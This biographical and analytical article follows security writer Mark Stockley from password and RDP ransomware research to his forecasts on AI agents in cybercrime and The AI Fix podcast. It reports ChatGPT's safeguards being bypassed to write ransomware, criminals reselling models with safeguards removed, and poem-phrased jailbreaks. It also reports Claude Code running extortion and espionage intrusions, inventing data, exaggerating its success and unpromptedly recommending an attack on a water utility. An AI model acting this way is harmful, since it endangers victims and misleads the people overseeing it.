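# Mark Stockley: from computer security writing to The AI Fix podcast

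## Security writing at Naked Security and Malwarebytes Labs

Mark Stockley is a writer and speaker on computer security who hosts The AI Fix, a podcast about artificial intelligence that he started with the security blogger Graham Cluley. His contributor biography on the trade news site Security Boulevard, *Mark Stockley*, lists him as a cybersecurity evangelist for Malwarebytes, an American security company, and its business-security unit, ThreatDown. A company's evangelist explains its field to the public by writing articles, giving talks and answering journalists' questions. Stockley had spent years describing how criminals break into computers, and he began covering AI once it seemed able to do some of their work. In January 2025 he warned Security Boulevard's readers about attackers that could compromise networks autonomously.

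Most of Stockley's earlier writing was about malware, which is software written to do harm on another person's computer. Ransomware recurs throughout his work. Malwarebytes' *Ransomware* defines it as malware that locks people out of their files or device and demands payment to restore access. The word now also covers the whole attack, in which criminals may steal an organisation's data as well as lock it. According to Malwarebytes, total ransom payments exceeded $1 billion in a year for the first time in 2023.

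### News from a company that sells protection

Stockley became known for his writing on two news sites owned by security companies, Malwarebytes Labs and Naked Security, which belonged to the British company Sophos. Such sites have editors, bylines and often a comments section, like the technology pages of a newspaper, but their owners fund the journalism by selling antivirus programs, firewalls and similar products.

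The owner gets attention in return. In *Why You Shouldn't Trust Password Meters*, an article for a consumer technology site, Harper (2016) described one of Stockley's experiments and credited "anti-virus maker Sophos". Malwarebytes has also sold more directly, offering a free 14-day antivirus trial on the same pages as its news. Malwarebytes' *Top Contributors* lists the chief marketing officer and several product marketers alongside the malware analysts and freelance journalists.

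Readers benefit because a writer at a security company can draw on break-ins that its investigators have worked on, which an outside reporter would rarely see. But the company also profits when people fear the threats in its articles, and it has little reason to publish anything that makes its products look unnecessary. It is therefore fair to ask whether Stockley's advice would still hold if those products did not exist.

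Naked Security grew out of Cluley's blogging at Sophos about subjects other than malware code, as he recounts in *Goodbye Naked Security?*. In October 2007 he started writing on a blog that Sophos had set up for its malware researchers, with a post about a plastic toy frog and fraudulent Facebook friend requests. The researchers tired of such posts, and in April 2008 Sophos gave him his own blog. His more popular posts sometimes took the company's entire website offline, so his colleague Carole Theriault organised a new site on sturdier infrastructure. It opened as Naked Security on 28 October 2010.

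Naked Security was meant to explain security in language anybody could understand, and with some personality. Cluley wrote more than 2,500 articles before he left Sophos in 2013. A speaker agency's profile, *Graham Cluley*, describes him as the site's editor and main writer and puts its traffic at 1.5 million page views a month, though the agency had an incentive to quote a good month. The readership was mixed. In the comments under Cluley's history, one reader recalls citing the site to senior managers to explain why a problem needed fixing, and another says they followed it from outside the industry.

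The site's dependence on its owner became clear in June 2020. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had bought Sophos three months earlier, and CRN's *Sophos Undertakes Company Restructuring, Staff Cuts Due To COVID-19* relayed reports that the company would cut up to 16 percent of its staff. Sources told The Register that Naked Security would close, according to Vumetric's *Sophos puts 100 at risk of redundancy as future of Naked Security* (2020). Sophos denied this, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *Sophos Confirms Restructuring Plans, Denies Blog Closure* a spokesperson promised more original reporting and deeper analysis. The site had won two European Security Blogger Awards that same week, for best corporate blog and best overall blog. Cluley called closing it a dumb idea because it had helped Sophos "punch far above its weight" in brand awareness.

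Naked Security lasted another three years. On 26 September 2023, Sophos told readers that it had moved the site's archive to its main news blog, which would now focus on research by its own threat team of more than 500 people. Paul Ducklin, by then the site's best-known writer, also gave the news on *Another T-Mobile breach, ThemeBleed, and farewell Naked Security*, an episode of Cluley's podcast Smashing Security. He was leaving Sophos that week after 28 and a half years.

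### Passwords, ransomware and remote logins

Stockley's datable work for Naked Security runs from March 2015 to mid-2020, though he may have started earlier. It is unclear whether Sophos employed him or hired him as an outside consultant. The site's podcast billed him as one of its "Sophos experts" in episodes including Sophos' *S2 Ep12* and one from May 2020 (Sophos, 2020). But in a 2019 article he introduced two fellow researchers as "Sophos's" and then added himself separately, which may suggest he was a contractor or may mean nothing.

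He was a regular on the podcast's second series. He sat on the panel for Sophos' *S2 Ep19* in December 2019, presented a later episode himself (Stockley's *S2 Ep30*, on web certificates, ultrasound attacks and backups), and returned for the end-of-series special. According to the podcast directory fyyd, he discussed there why Pablo Escobar's brother was suing Apple for $2.6 billion. Ducklin and Doug Aamoth presented a much later episode, Ducklin's *S3 Ep97*, without him.

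Stockley wrote articles about password strength meters, the coloured bars that rate a new password as the user types it. In *Why you can’t trust password strength meters*, published by Sophos in March 2015, he explained that the only good way to measure a password's strength is to try to crack it, which takes more time and computing power than a website can spare. Simple meters therefore estimate entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from the password's length and its mix of letters, digits and symbols. A high score suggests resistance to brute force, in which a machine guesses at random, but real attackers usually start with dictionary words and popular passwords. They then try common changes, such as replacing the letter O with a zero or adding a number to the end.

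To show the gap, he took five passwords from a public list of the 10,000 most common, including abc123, trustno1 and iloveyou!, and cracked every one in under a second on a two-year-old laptop. He then tested them on the first five password meters he found by searching Google as a web developer might. A meter had to reject all five passwords to pass. None passed, and one rated all five "good".

He ran the test again about eighteen months later for Sophos' *Why you still can’t trust password strength meters*, this time using zxcvbn, an open-source meter that Dropbox and WordPress use, as a control. It marked all five passwords "very weak". The other five meters failed again. Stockley pointed out that accepting even one of these dreadful passwords shows a meter is not good enough, but rejecting all five does not prove it is good.

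That is a harsh pass mark, and two of the meters in the second test got only one password wrong. Five search results are also a small sample. But larger academic studies found similar problems. Stockley quoted Concordia University researchers who had found common meters highly inconsistent, and *Effectiveness and Soundness of Commercial Password Strength Meters* (2015), a paper from the NDSS security symposium, reports that some popular ones were "stunningly inaccurate". He also cited contrary evidence from Microsoft researchers, who had found that people who saw a meter tended to choose stronger passwords than people who saw none, and that the type of meter made no significant difference.

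By November 2017 he was writing about ransomware that criminals ran by hand. Most readers knew ransomware as something that arrived in bulk, through malicious emails or self-copying programs such as WannaCry. In *Ransomware-spreading hackers sneak in through RDP*, Stockley (2017) described intruders who logged in to small companies one at a time through the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), a Microsoft system that lets technicians operate Windows computers remotely.

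The attackers looked for machines with RDP open to the internet and used a tool called NLBrute to guess the password. Once in, they created new administrator accounts so that a changed password would not keep them out. They disabled the anti-malware software. They also shut down databases, because a running database locks its files and ransomware cannot encrypt a locked file. Then they deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and finally they started the ransomware. Even old ransomware was enough on a machine in that state. One attacker had left a folder with four kinds and had run each in turn until one worked. The largest victim in Sophos's investigation had 120 staff, and most had 30 or fewer.

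Stockley did not discover any of this himself, and he thanked the Sophos specialists Peter Mackenzie and Ducklin at the top of the piece. He contributed the explanation and the advice that followed from it. He advised companies to switch RDP off where nobody needs it, put it behind a virtual private network (an encrypted private connection) where somebody does, require a one-time code as well as a password, install updates promptly, and lock out anyone who keeps guessing. He calculated that a five-minute wait after every three guesses limits an attacker to 36 guesses an hour. Two of the recommendations name Sophos firewalls, but the advice doesn't depend on them, since other companies' products do the same job and switching RDP off costs nothing.

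Two years later, the Sophos white paper *RDP Exposed* (2019), by Boddy, Jones and Stockley, examined how much password guessing goes on. The researchers placed ten honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract attackers, in Amazon data centres around the world. Each ran Windows Server with its factory settings and a password too strong to guess. Over 30 days in April and May 2019, the decoys logged 4,298,513 failed logins. That is about 600 guesses an hour for each machine, many times what a simple lockout would have allowed. An attacker found the Paris machine in 1 minute and 24 seconds. The Singapore machine took the longest to find, at just over 15 hours.

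Attackers differed in method. One made 109,934 guesses against the decoy in Ireland over ten days, using just three usernames, one of them the Irish word for administrator. Another combined surnames with every initial, from ABrown to YBrown and onwards, and made only nine guesses at each, apparently hoping that an ordinary employee had a terrible password.

The experiment measured login attempts but could not show how often password guessing succeeds. The logs captured usernames but not passwords, so the paper's claims about attackers' password lists are inferences. Its boldest claim, that targeted ransomware gangs had almost entirely stopped using other ways to break in, is based on Sophos's knowledge of five ransomware families, not on data from the decoys.

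Stockley's article accompanying the Sophos paper *RDP exposed* contrasted these results with that summer's big security story, BlueKeep. Researchers had disclosed this flaw in RDP, which criminals might turn into a self-spreading attack, and the industry was waiting for that to happen. Stockley argued that password guessing was a less dramatic threat but was already letting ransomware gangs into hospitals and city administrations. He did not think lecturing users would help, because it was unreasonable to expect people to stop choosing bad passwords, so administrators had to fix the problem.

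### The move to Malwarebytes Labs

Stockley was writing for Malwarebytes Labs by 22 October 2021, when Malwarebytes published his article on why backups fail just as ransomware victims need them most. The question followed from his 2017 piece, in which attackers had deleted the backups first. It is unclear when he stopped working for Naked Security, or whether the 2020 cuts had anything to do with it. Smashing Security's *Anna Brading* records that Brading, who had run Naked Security and hosted its podcast, also moved to Malwarebytes, where she became director of content.

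Malwarebytes Labs, where Stockley moved next, resembled Naked Security. RSA Conference's *Wendy Zamora*, a profile of a former editor-in-chief, describes a team of writers and researchers that had also won several blogger awards and whose work national newspapers regularly cited.

At Malwarebytes he took his argument about passwords further, publishing *Why (almost) everything we told you about passwords was wrong* in October 2022. He summarised it in May 2023 in Malwarebytes' *The one and only password tip you need*, saying that some of the standard advice was wrong, some misguided and some counterproductive, and that decades of repeating it had barely improved the passwords people chose. The "we" in the 2022 title rightly included him, since his own articles of 2015 and 2016 had ended by sending readers to a Sophos video on how to pick a proper password.

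The one tip was to turn on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Among the common versions, Stockley ranked a prompt on the user's phone above a code from an app, and a code by text message last. He told readers not to let anyone call any of them bad, because even the weakest would let them ignore the rest of the password advice they were "probably ignoring already". Security specialists often warn people off text-message codes, and a reader who hears only the warning may end up with no second factor. Stockley's links led to free settings on Google, Facebook and similar services, so he wasn't using the advice to sell a product.

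He made the same case to employers in BetaNews' *Passwords cling on to celebrate another World Password Day*. Speaking as a senior threat intelligence researcher at Malwarebytes, he argued that the more rules an organisation sets, the less likely people are to follow them.

Security Boulevard's biography calls Stockley "a key figure in the success of" both sites, but contributors or their employers usually supply such texts, and there is little independent support for this one. The awards went to the sites as a whole. Vumetric's *We won! Naked Security scoops “Legends of security” award* (2020) reports that Naked Security's team singled out Brading as editor-in-chief when announcing the 2020 prizes. Cluley's history of the site credits Theriault, Ducklin, Chet Wisniewski and Lisa Vaas by name, though it mostly covers the years before 2013. Outside sources do confirm that other people in the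 field read and used Stockley's work. A columnist in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Pitfalls of Password Strength Meters* named Stockley and cited his experiment as a reason to think that a poor meter may be worse than useless. SecurityWeek attributed the findings to Sophos when it covered the hand-run ransomware attacks of 2017.

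## Reports and forecasts on AI in cybercrime, 2023 to 2026

### Asking ChatGPT for ransomware

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the security press began predicting that it would permanently change cybercrime. The chatbot could write computer code as well as prose, so people with no programming skill might be able to make malware. By March 2023 Stockley had read too many "baseless assertions" about this, and he decided to find out for himself. He knew what ransomware does but had never written any C, the programming language mostly used to write it.

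He described the result in ThreatDown's *ChatGPT happy to write ransomware, just really bad at it*. ChatGPT refused a direct request, but he easily got past its safeguards. The code it wrote broke off in places that guaranteed it would never run, switched between programming languages and lost features from earlier versions. Stockley concluded that it would baffle beginners and be useless to experts. Criminals also had easier options, since several kinds of finished ransomware were already in circulation.

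He tried again on 30 November 2023, the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, using the newer GPT-4 model. In ThreatDown's *Will ChatGPT write ransomware?* he said he had changed his mind. He now had a basic program that worked, and ChatGPT had raised no objection. It had also helped him through the errors he hit when turning the code into a program his computer could run. This help impressed him more than the code did, because it had reduced what might have been days of work to an hour or two.

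Stockley still had one of his two reasons for calm, which was that criminals didn't need ChatGPT to get ransomware. An attack also takes infrastructure, tools and criminal contacts, which a chatbot can't supply. He thought the immediate danger was that more people with fewer skills would try cybercrime.

Stockley's two conversations are thin evidence about criminals, and he did not report trying the program against any security software. But because he set the same task eight months apart, as he had with the password meters, he could show how fast the models were improving. The finding was not new. TechTalks' *Can ChatGPT write malware?* (2023) presents it as a leading security firm's confirmation of what numerous studies had found.

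According to ThreatDown's *2025 Guide to Cybercrime in the Age of AI* (2025), malware written with ChatGPT appeared on underground forums within a month of the chatbot's launch. Researchers at HP later found a real campaign with obvious signs of AI-written code, but the malware it spread was otherwise unremarkable.

### The argument about labour

By early 2025 the predicted wave of AI malware had not arrived, and Stockley offered an explanation in ThreatDown's *AI as you know it is dead* (2025). Criminals were using generative AI, he wrote, but "it just doesn't make much difference". He cited OpenAI's account of three hacking groups that had used ChatGPT for tasks such as researching targets and debugging malware. OpenAI judged that the groups had gained only "limited, incremental capabilities".

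Stockley's explanation was that generative AI had not removed the main obstacle, the human labour each attack takes. Criminals who target large organisations, a practice the industry calls big game ransomware, still run their attacks by hand, like the intruders he had described in 2017. Stockley wrote that most people in the field think this labour is why there are few ransomware attacks each month compared with other kinds of cyberattack. A chatbot can polish a fraudulent email or fix a script, but a skilled person still has to run the attack, so using one doesn't let a gang take on many more victims.

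AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps using other software, might remove that limit. Stockley's examples were Anthropic's Computer use, which lets a model control programs on a computer, and OpenAI's Operator, which navigates the web. A gang could use agents as extra staff to attack many organisations at once. In the Fortune article *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary*, Vasquez (2025) quoted him as saying that agents could scale up big game ransomware "enormously", making such attacks "an everyday norm" and overwhelming security teams.

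A month earlier, in Security Boulevard's *Beware the Rise of the Autonomous Cyber Attacker*, Stockley had predicted how the technology would reach criminals. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had already built a team of agents that could exploit software flaws it had no prior knowledge of. Stockley expected autonomous attacks to begin as academic exercises or in the hands of well-resourced agencies, then spread to criminals as the technology became cheaper and easier to use. Regulation might restrain legitimate users, but he was certain that criminals would get the technology anyway.

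He advised defenders to use automation for now, both to keep their attack surface (the things an intruder could break into) as small as possible and to free their security staff for the most important work. Later, he said, they should invest in their own security agents. As with his 2017 advice, companies could follow much of this without buying his employer's products.

The weakest part of Stockley's argument is his claim that a shortage of labour limits ransomware, which he supported only by citing a common belief. Gangs also need victims who can pay and ways to launder the money and avoid the police. If one of these limits gangs more than labour does, cheap labour would increase break-ins more than ransoms. Defenders are short of skilled people too. Stockley cited a World Economic Forum finding that 67 percent of organisations had a moderate-to-critical skills gap in cybersecurity. AI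 agents could fill the gap on both sides, and he did not establish which side would gain more.

In April 2025, Stockley told MIT Technology Review that agents would eventually carry out most cyberattacks. That goes much further than predicting a rise in big game ransomware, because it covers every kind of attack and requires agents to launch more of them than humans and simpler automated tools combined. The prediction has no deadline, so current evidence can only indicate whether attacks are moving in that direction.

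### The State of Malware reports

Malwarebytes made a similar case in *State of Malware*, its yearly threat report. According to ThreatDown's *2025 State of Malware Report* (2025), a summary of that year's edition, AI helped both attackers and defenders in 2024 but had limited overall impact, and known ransomware attacks rose 13 percent without much help from AI.

Malwarebytes was more cautious in the report than in its publicity. A passage quoted in its *New AI “agents” could hold people for ransom in 2025* (2025) begins "If agentic AIs arrive in 2025", and Stockley wrote that 2025 "could be" the year AI changed cybersecurity. The company's press release was headlined *Agentic AI Will Revolutionize Cybercrime in 2025* (2025).

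A year later, ThreatDown's *2026 State of Malware* (2026) declared that cybercrime had entered its "machine-scale era". The report took most of its evidence about AI from other organisations. An IBM analysis found that AI played a role in 16 percent of breaches in 2025 and deepfakes (faked voices or video of real people) accounted for 35 percent of those, or about 6 percent of all breaches. Google's Big Sleep system had found 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. An independent researcher, Efi Weiss, had built a system that could write code to exploit a newly published flaw in as little as 15 minutes. The report also cited an MIT study in which an AI model took control of a corporate network in under an hour with no human help, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026).

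In its own data, ThreatDown found that "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions, in which human attackers operate the victim's computers directly, still dominated attacks on businesses in 2025. Known ransomware attacks rose 8 percent to a new record. ThreatDown compiles that count from the websites where gangs name their victims, so it misses victims the gangs never list, and it doesn't record whether AI was involved. For 2026, the company predicted "fully autonomous ransomware pipelines" that would let individuals and small crews attack several targets at once, on a scale never seen before.

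It is hard to tell how much of either edition Stockley wrote, since no known byline credits him. His name is on two ThreatDown posts promoting them: his 2025 article about agents and *Machine-scale cybercrime* (2026), which announced the 2026 edition. He also presented the 2026 findings in a ThreatDown webinar, *Machine-Scale Cybercrime*, with Shawn Dorsey, who leads the company's managed security services. The 2025 report described criminals' tools as "feature complete", the phrase Stockley had used for ransomware in March 2023, which suggests he may have had a larger role. He may have drafted that passage, or a colleague may have read his article.

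### Cybercrime in the Age of AI

ThreatDown publishes a separate series on AI, with no named author. The 2025 guide made the labour argument in words very close to Stockley's, warning that "we could soon live in a world where well-funded ransomware gangs" attack many targets at once. It also cited his second ChatGPT test and credited it to "ThreatDown researchers".

The next edition, ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, came out in July 2026. ThreatDown credits the post announcing it to a writer other than Stockley, but his work again appears among the report's sources. The first footnote leads to his post about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI had "fully defeated" most of the ways people prove their identity. ThreatDown used the remark to support a statement about what criminals can do with AI, but it is one executive's opinion and not a measurement.

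The original research in the 2026 edition is more useful. ThreatDown's researchers examined the websites that sell AI tools to criminals and found that very few sellers had trained their own model. Most offered a mainstream model with its safeguards bypassed, resold access to one at a higher price, or took the money and disappeared.

The researchers also counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with labels such as "uncensored" that imply they no longer refuse harmful requests. New ones appeared about three times as fast in the second quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025. Users had downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days. The downloads are weak evidence of crime, because hobbyists and security researchers also use such models and publishers choose the labels themselves.

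ThreatDown argued that criminals would increasingly prefer free models that run on their own machines, where no AI company can watch them. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, disagreed in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), published the same month. He said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require considerable expertise and computing power.

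The main warning in ThreatDown's report was that criminals would be able to buy a model comparable to Claude Mythos within about six months, or by roughly January 2027. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from public release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that Chinese models of similar ability would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in internal tests in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months. It later measured a smaller gap but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent advances, including Mythos. ThreatDown's estimate of six months was therefore early but plausible. Its claim that the report contained "no 'what ifs'" was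 harder to justify, because the main warning was a forecast.

### What attackers have done with agents

The first strong evidence for Stockley's argument came in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to extort organisations in healthcare, defence, emergency services and local government. According to ThreatDown's 2026 *State of Malware*, the agent searched thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, collected passwords, entered networks, analysed the stolen data and wrote ransom notes suited to each victim's finances. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a criminal team, which is nearly what Stockley had described six months before.

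In November Anthropic disclosed a more autonomous operation. Suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Experts had thought fully autonomous attacks were still 12 to 18 months away.

AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign, Technology Magazine (2026) reported. People still approved the major steps and redirected the agents when necessary. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes invented data and login details or exaggerated its success. The human share was small, but it included work that the rest of the campaign depended on. This only partly answers Stockley's argument, which doesn't require attacks to run without people. If one skilled operator can supervise several break-ins at once, labour already limits attackers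 less than it did.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's entire account. ThreatDown acknowledged these doubts but replied that the MIT study had shown such an attack to be technically feasible. Feasibility is not evidence that the attack happened as Anthropic described. ThreatDown also called the campaign a "cybercrime operation", although the suspects were government spies. A state can afford to spend heavily on a few valuable targets, so its methods are a poor guide to what ransomware gangs find worthwhile.

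The threat intelligence firm Recorded Future viewed the same year differently. In *State of Security* (2026), it judged that 2025 was "not a breakout year" for AI-driven operations and that most of the use it had observed was at an early stage. It considered faster and more convincing deception a more immediate risk than autonomous attacks. Recorded Future also profits from worry about cyberattacks, which makes its restraint somewhat more credible.

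Criminal cases became more common in 2026. In one case, which the cloud security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, a lone hacker used agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including data theft and negotiation with the victim. At one point an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. Researchers at Sygnia described another lone attacker who used AI to do weeks of work in 72 hours. By July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) had concluded that AI now did the hands-on work inside live intrusions and the practice had spread from governments to ordinary criminals.

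JadePuffer was less effective at making money. Walton told Axios that AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attacker had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. The case supports Stockley's view that agents can replace skilled intruders, but also the objection that a ransomware gang needs more than intruders, including a way to receive payment and return the files.

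An attack on a Mexican water utility in early 2026 had a similarly mixed result. The attacker had no experience with industrial equipment. Without being asked, Claude found a control system on the utility's network, identified it as important and recommended attacking it, but the attempt failed.

### Capability and the share of attacks

These companies all sell security or AI, so the AI Security Institute's tests are valuable as evidence from outside the industry. The institute builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get through them on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, which would take a human professional about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported.

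The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate chain of weaknesses for the model to find. Zero Energy had been through a security design review and had no intentional way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

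The test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real intruder using the public version would face more resistance. But the result strongly supports the central step in Stockley's argument, that an agent can do the work of a skilled intruder. At that price, labour would hardly limit anyone. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

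Safeguards may not keep such abilities from criminals for long. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argued that people will share capable models much as they now share hacking tools, and that models running on private machines will have no guardrails. He also saw no way to remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs it to review software for flaws. He had been less definite the previous autumn. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) called their predictions speculation and acknowledged that AI attacks might not develop as people feared.

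These figures don't establish what share of real attacks agents carry out, and nobody appears to have measured it. IBM's 16 percent covers any breach in which AI played a role, including those where a person used it to fake a voice. The 80 to 90 percent figure describes the division of labour within a single campaign. ThreatDown's counts record victims and techniques, but not whether a person or an agent carried out each attack.

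Measuring the share of cybercrime that involves AI would be difficult. ThreatDown's 2025 guide said that no reliable marker separates AI-written code from human code. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses the victim's own software may look much like a human intruder. AI companies can see misuse of their own services but not of models that criminals run privately.

If agents had removed the labour limit in 2025, ransomware attacks should have surged, but by ThreatDown's own count their growth slowed from 13 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. By this indirect measure, Stockley's suggestion that 2025 might be the turning point was premature, at least for ransomware. The figures for 2026 will be a better test, because agents became able to take over a whole simulated network unaided that year.

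## The AI Fix, with Graham Cluley and then without him

Stockley's articles for ThreatDown dealt with one use of AI, cybercrime. He began discussing the rest of the field on The AI Fix in 2024, after his second ChatGPT experiment and several months before he warned of autonomous attackers in January 2025. He kept writing about cybercrime alongside the podcast, so his subject didn't widen in steps from malware to criminal AI and then to AI in general.

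### Launch and format

The archive on Cluley's website lists the first episode of *The AI Fix* under 15 April 2024. Episode 2 followed in May, episode 3 on 4 June and episode 4 on 25 June. Cluley announced the podcast on his blog on 26 June, and it came out weekly from then on.

That announcement, Cluley's *Introducing… The AI Fix podcast*, is the closest thing to a founders' account of why they started the show. He wrote that "a lot has changed" since he last launched a podcast, Smashing Security, in December 2016. He promised a humorous look at the biggest technological revolution since the internet. Stockley doesn't appear to have published his own reasons.

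In the first episode, Cluley tried to convince Stockley that AI does not exist. He cited a bad hotel room in San Francisco, ChatGPT's refusal to supply insults for the singer Gary Barlow, and what he called "Wizard of Oz style sleight of hand" by Amazon, meaning a trick in which hidden people do work that a machine appears to do.

A typical episode with both hosts began with several odd news items, and then each host told the other a longer story. According to the show notes for episode 79, from December 2025, the news included Google's Gemini 3 model and an AI teddy bear that had talked to children about arson. Cluley's story was about a lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI by a former employee who had warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Stockley's was about a paper reporting that language models will answer forbidden requests if the user writes them as poems.

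The two men tended to choose different material. In the last months of their partnership, Cluley covered an AI-generated country song, deepfake teachers in British schools and robot companions for pets. Stockley more often brought research, such as a study of whether chatbots answer better when users are rude to them and another on new ways to corrupt a model through its training. He had done much the same job at Sophos, where he explained specialists' findings to outsiders.

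### The award and the audience

The podcast's standard description calls it "Winner of Best New Podcast 2025" without naming who gave the award. The award probably came from the European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards, held in London on 4 June 2025. Nash's *Industry Veterans and New Talent Recognised at European Cybersecurity Blogger Awards 2025* lists The AI Fix as the winner of "The Newcomer", a category whose name doesn't mention podcasts.

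Eskenzi PR organised the awards, and Keeper Security, which sells password management software, sponsored them. The judges included the heads of both companies and the editor of Infosecurity Magazine, and the public also voted. Cluley had asked his readers for their votes in *The AI Fix nominated for top podcast award. Vote now!* (Cluley, 2025), joking that the show needed help because it was "neither a blog nor about cybersecurity". The prize came from the cybersecurity industry, where both hosts were already well known, so it is poor evidence of what AI specialists thought of the show.

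The audience seems to have been loyal and fairly small. The entry for Stockley's *The AI Fix* (2024) on the podcast news site Podnews gives an average rating of 4.9 from 180 ratings across three services. According to a tracking site's page on Cluley and Stockley's *The AI Fix*, the show occasionally appeared in Apple's British technology chart between late February and early April 2026, ranking between 72nd and 99th.

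Smashing Security, which had about 10 million downloads by 2024, gave the newer show some publicity. When Cluley needed a week off from Smashing Security, he ran "choice cuts" from The AI Fix instead. He also invited Stockley on as a guest.

### Stockley and his guests

Episode 85, on 27 January 2026, was the last to credit both men as presenters. From episode 86, on 3 February, only Stockley is credited. Cluley's archive of *The AI Fix* also stops at episode 85. Neither man is known to have given a public reason for the change.

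Stockley replaced Cluley with a different guest nearly every week. Some co-hosted, including David Ruiz, a colleague from Malwarebytes, and Corey Noles of the AI newsletter The Neuron. He interviewed others, such as the venture capitalist Mercedes Bent, who in episode 90 described five ways the AI bubble could burst and argued that AI would create jobs rather than destroy them.

The interviews brought in industry insiders, but also people with something to sell. In episode 95, Tamara Nall discussed romantic relationships between people and AI. According to the episode's notes, an estimated 2 percent of American adults are in such a relationship, but none of the seven links in the notes leads to a source for the figure. Three go to businesses or projects that appear to be Nall's own.

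Mike Fey, who appeared in episode 96 to talk about the future of office work, is chief executive of Island, which sells a web browser for businesses and sponsored the episode. The notes disclose the sponsorship in their first sentence, but the arrangement is still awkward because an interviewer has less reason to press a guest whose company is paying.

Anthropic also advertised on the show. In one copy of the show notes, a line inviting listeners to try its chatbot, Claude, appears under every episode from 77 to 90. Podcasts can add advertising lines to old notes, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was already paying when episode 77 came out in November 2025. One copy of what is apparently episode 100's entry has an Anthropic line, and another copy has none.

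Anthropic was also a frequent subject. The notes include mocking remarks about the length of the "constitution" it wrote for Claude and the vague resignation letter of one of its safety leads, as well as a report that it leaked its own source code by accident. There is no sign that an advertiser influenced the show in less visible ways, such as through the stories it left out. Listeners to The AI Fix had to keep track of several interests that changed from week to week, whereas Stockley's readers at Naked Security and Malwarebytes Labs had to allow for one owner with products to sell.

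The Audible page for Stockley's *The AI Fix* (2024) lists 14 May 2026 as the release date of episode 100, again with Noles. It was still the latest episode a month later, which was unusual for a weekly show. It is unclear whether Stockley ended the podcast there, took a break or resumed it later.

### From talking dolphins to superintelligence

The podcast covered a wide range of topics from the beginning. Episode 3 was partly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Episode 4 covered the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow. Three weeks later the hosts asked whether AI could speak dolphin. In November 2024, episodes 24 and 25 covered superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

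The podcast returned to some subjects repeatedly, including ARC, a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In August 2024 the hosts mentioned the prize for solving it. By December 2025 they were discussing an "explosion of progress" on the second version, and in April 2026 Stockley introduced a third version, which even the best models had failed.

The podcast also covered investment in AI. In episode 78, on 25 November 2025, Stockley asked whether AI was a bubble, with investors paying far more than the technology would ever earn back. The episode notes call this "the big question everyone is avoiding". That is plainly a joke, since the notes link to an investor's billion-dollar bet that the bubble would pop and to a remark by Google's chief executive about "elements of irrationality" in the boom.

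Two months later, in his last episode with Cluley, Stockley explained why Yann LeCun thinks the AI industry is wrong about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, had recently left Meta. He argues that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about the physical world to reason and plan as people do. He wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data how the world changes and how its own actions would affect it. He has founded a company to build such systems, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

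The hundredth episode raised the question of whether AI would keep people as pets or use them as batteries. All five of its links lead to business news, including job cuts at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's deal to rent computing power from SpaceX, so they don't help listeners follow up the argument about humanity's long-term future.

It is hard to tell what Stockley believes about these larger questions. Explaining LeCun's case doesn't mean he agrees with it, and the choice between pets and batteries is a joke borrowed from science fiction. The closest thing to a position is in the notes to episode 87, from February 2026, in which he "explains why you shouldn't put off worrying about AI" until after a pilates class. That suggests he considered the matter urgent, but it doesn't identify the danger. His clear, attributable predictions are still those about cybercrime.

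He also continued to cover security. Episode 89 included a warning against "vibe" passwords, which a chatbot makes up. They look random but follow patterns that an attacker can learn. Stockley had also shown that passwords can look stronger than they are in his 2015 work on password meters.

### The Assistant Axis

Stockley's story in episode 86 came from research on the characters that chatbots play. Developers train a language model to act as a helpful assistant, but it can also answer as a pirate or a therapist if a user asks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), an Anthropic-supported paper by Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues, examines what changes inside a model when it switches character.

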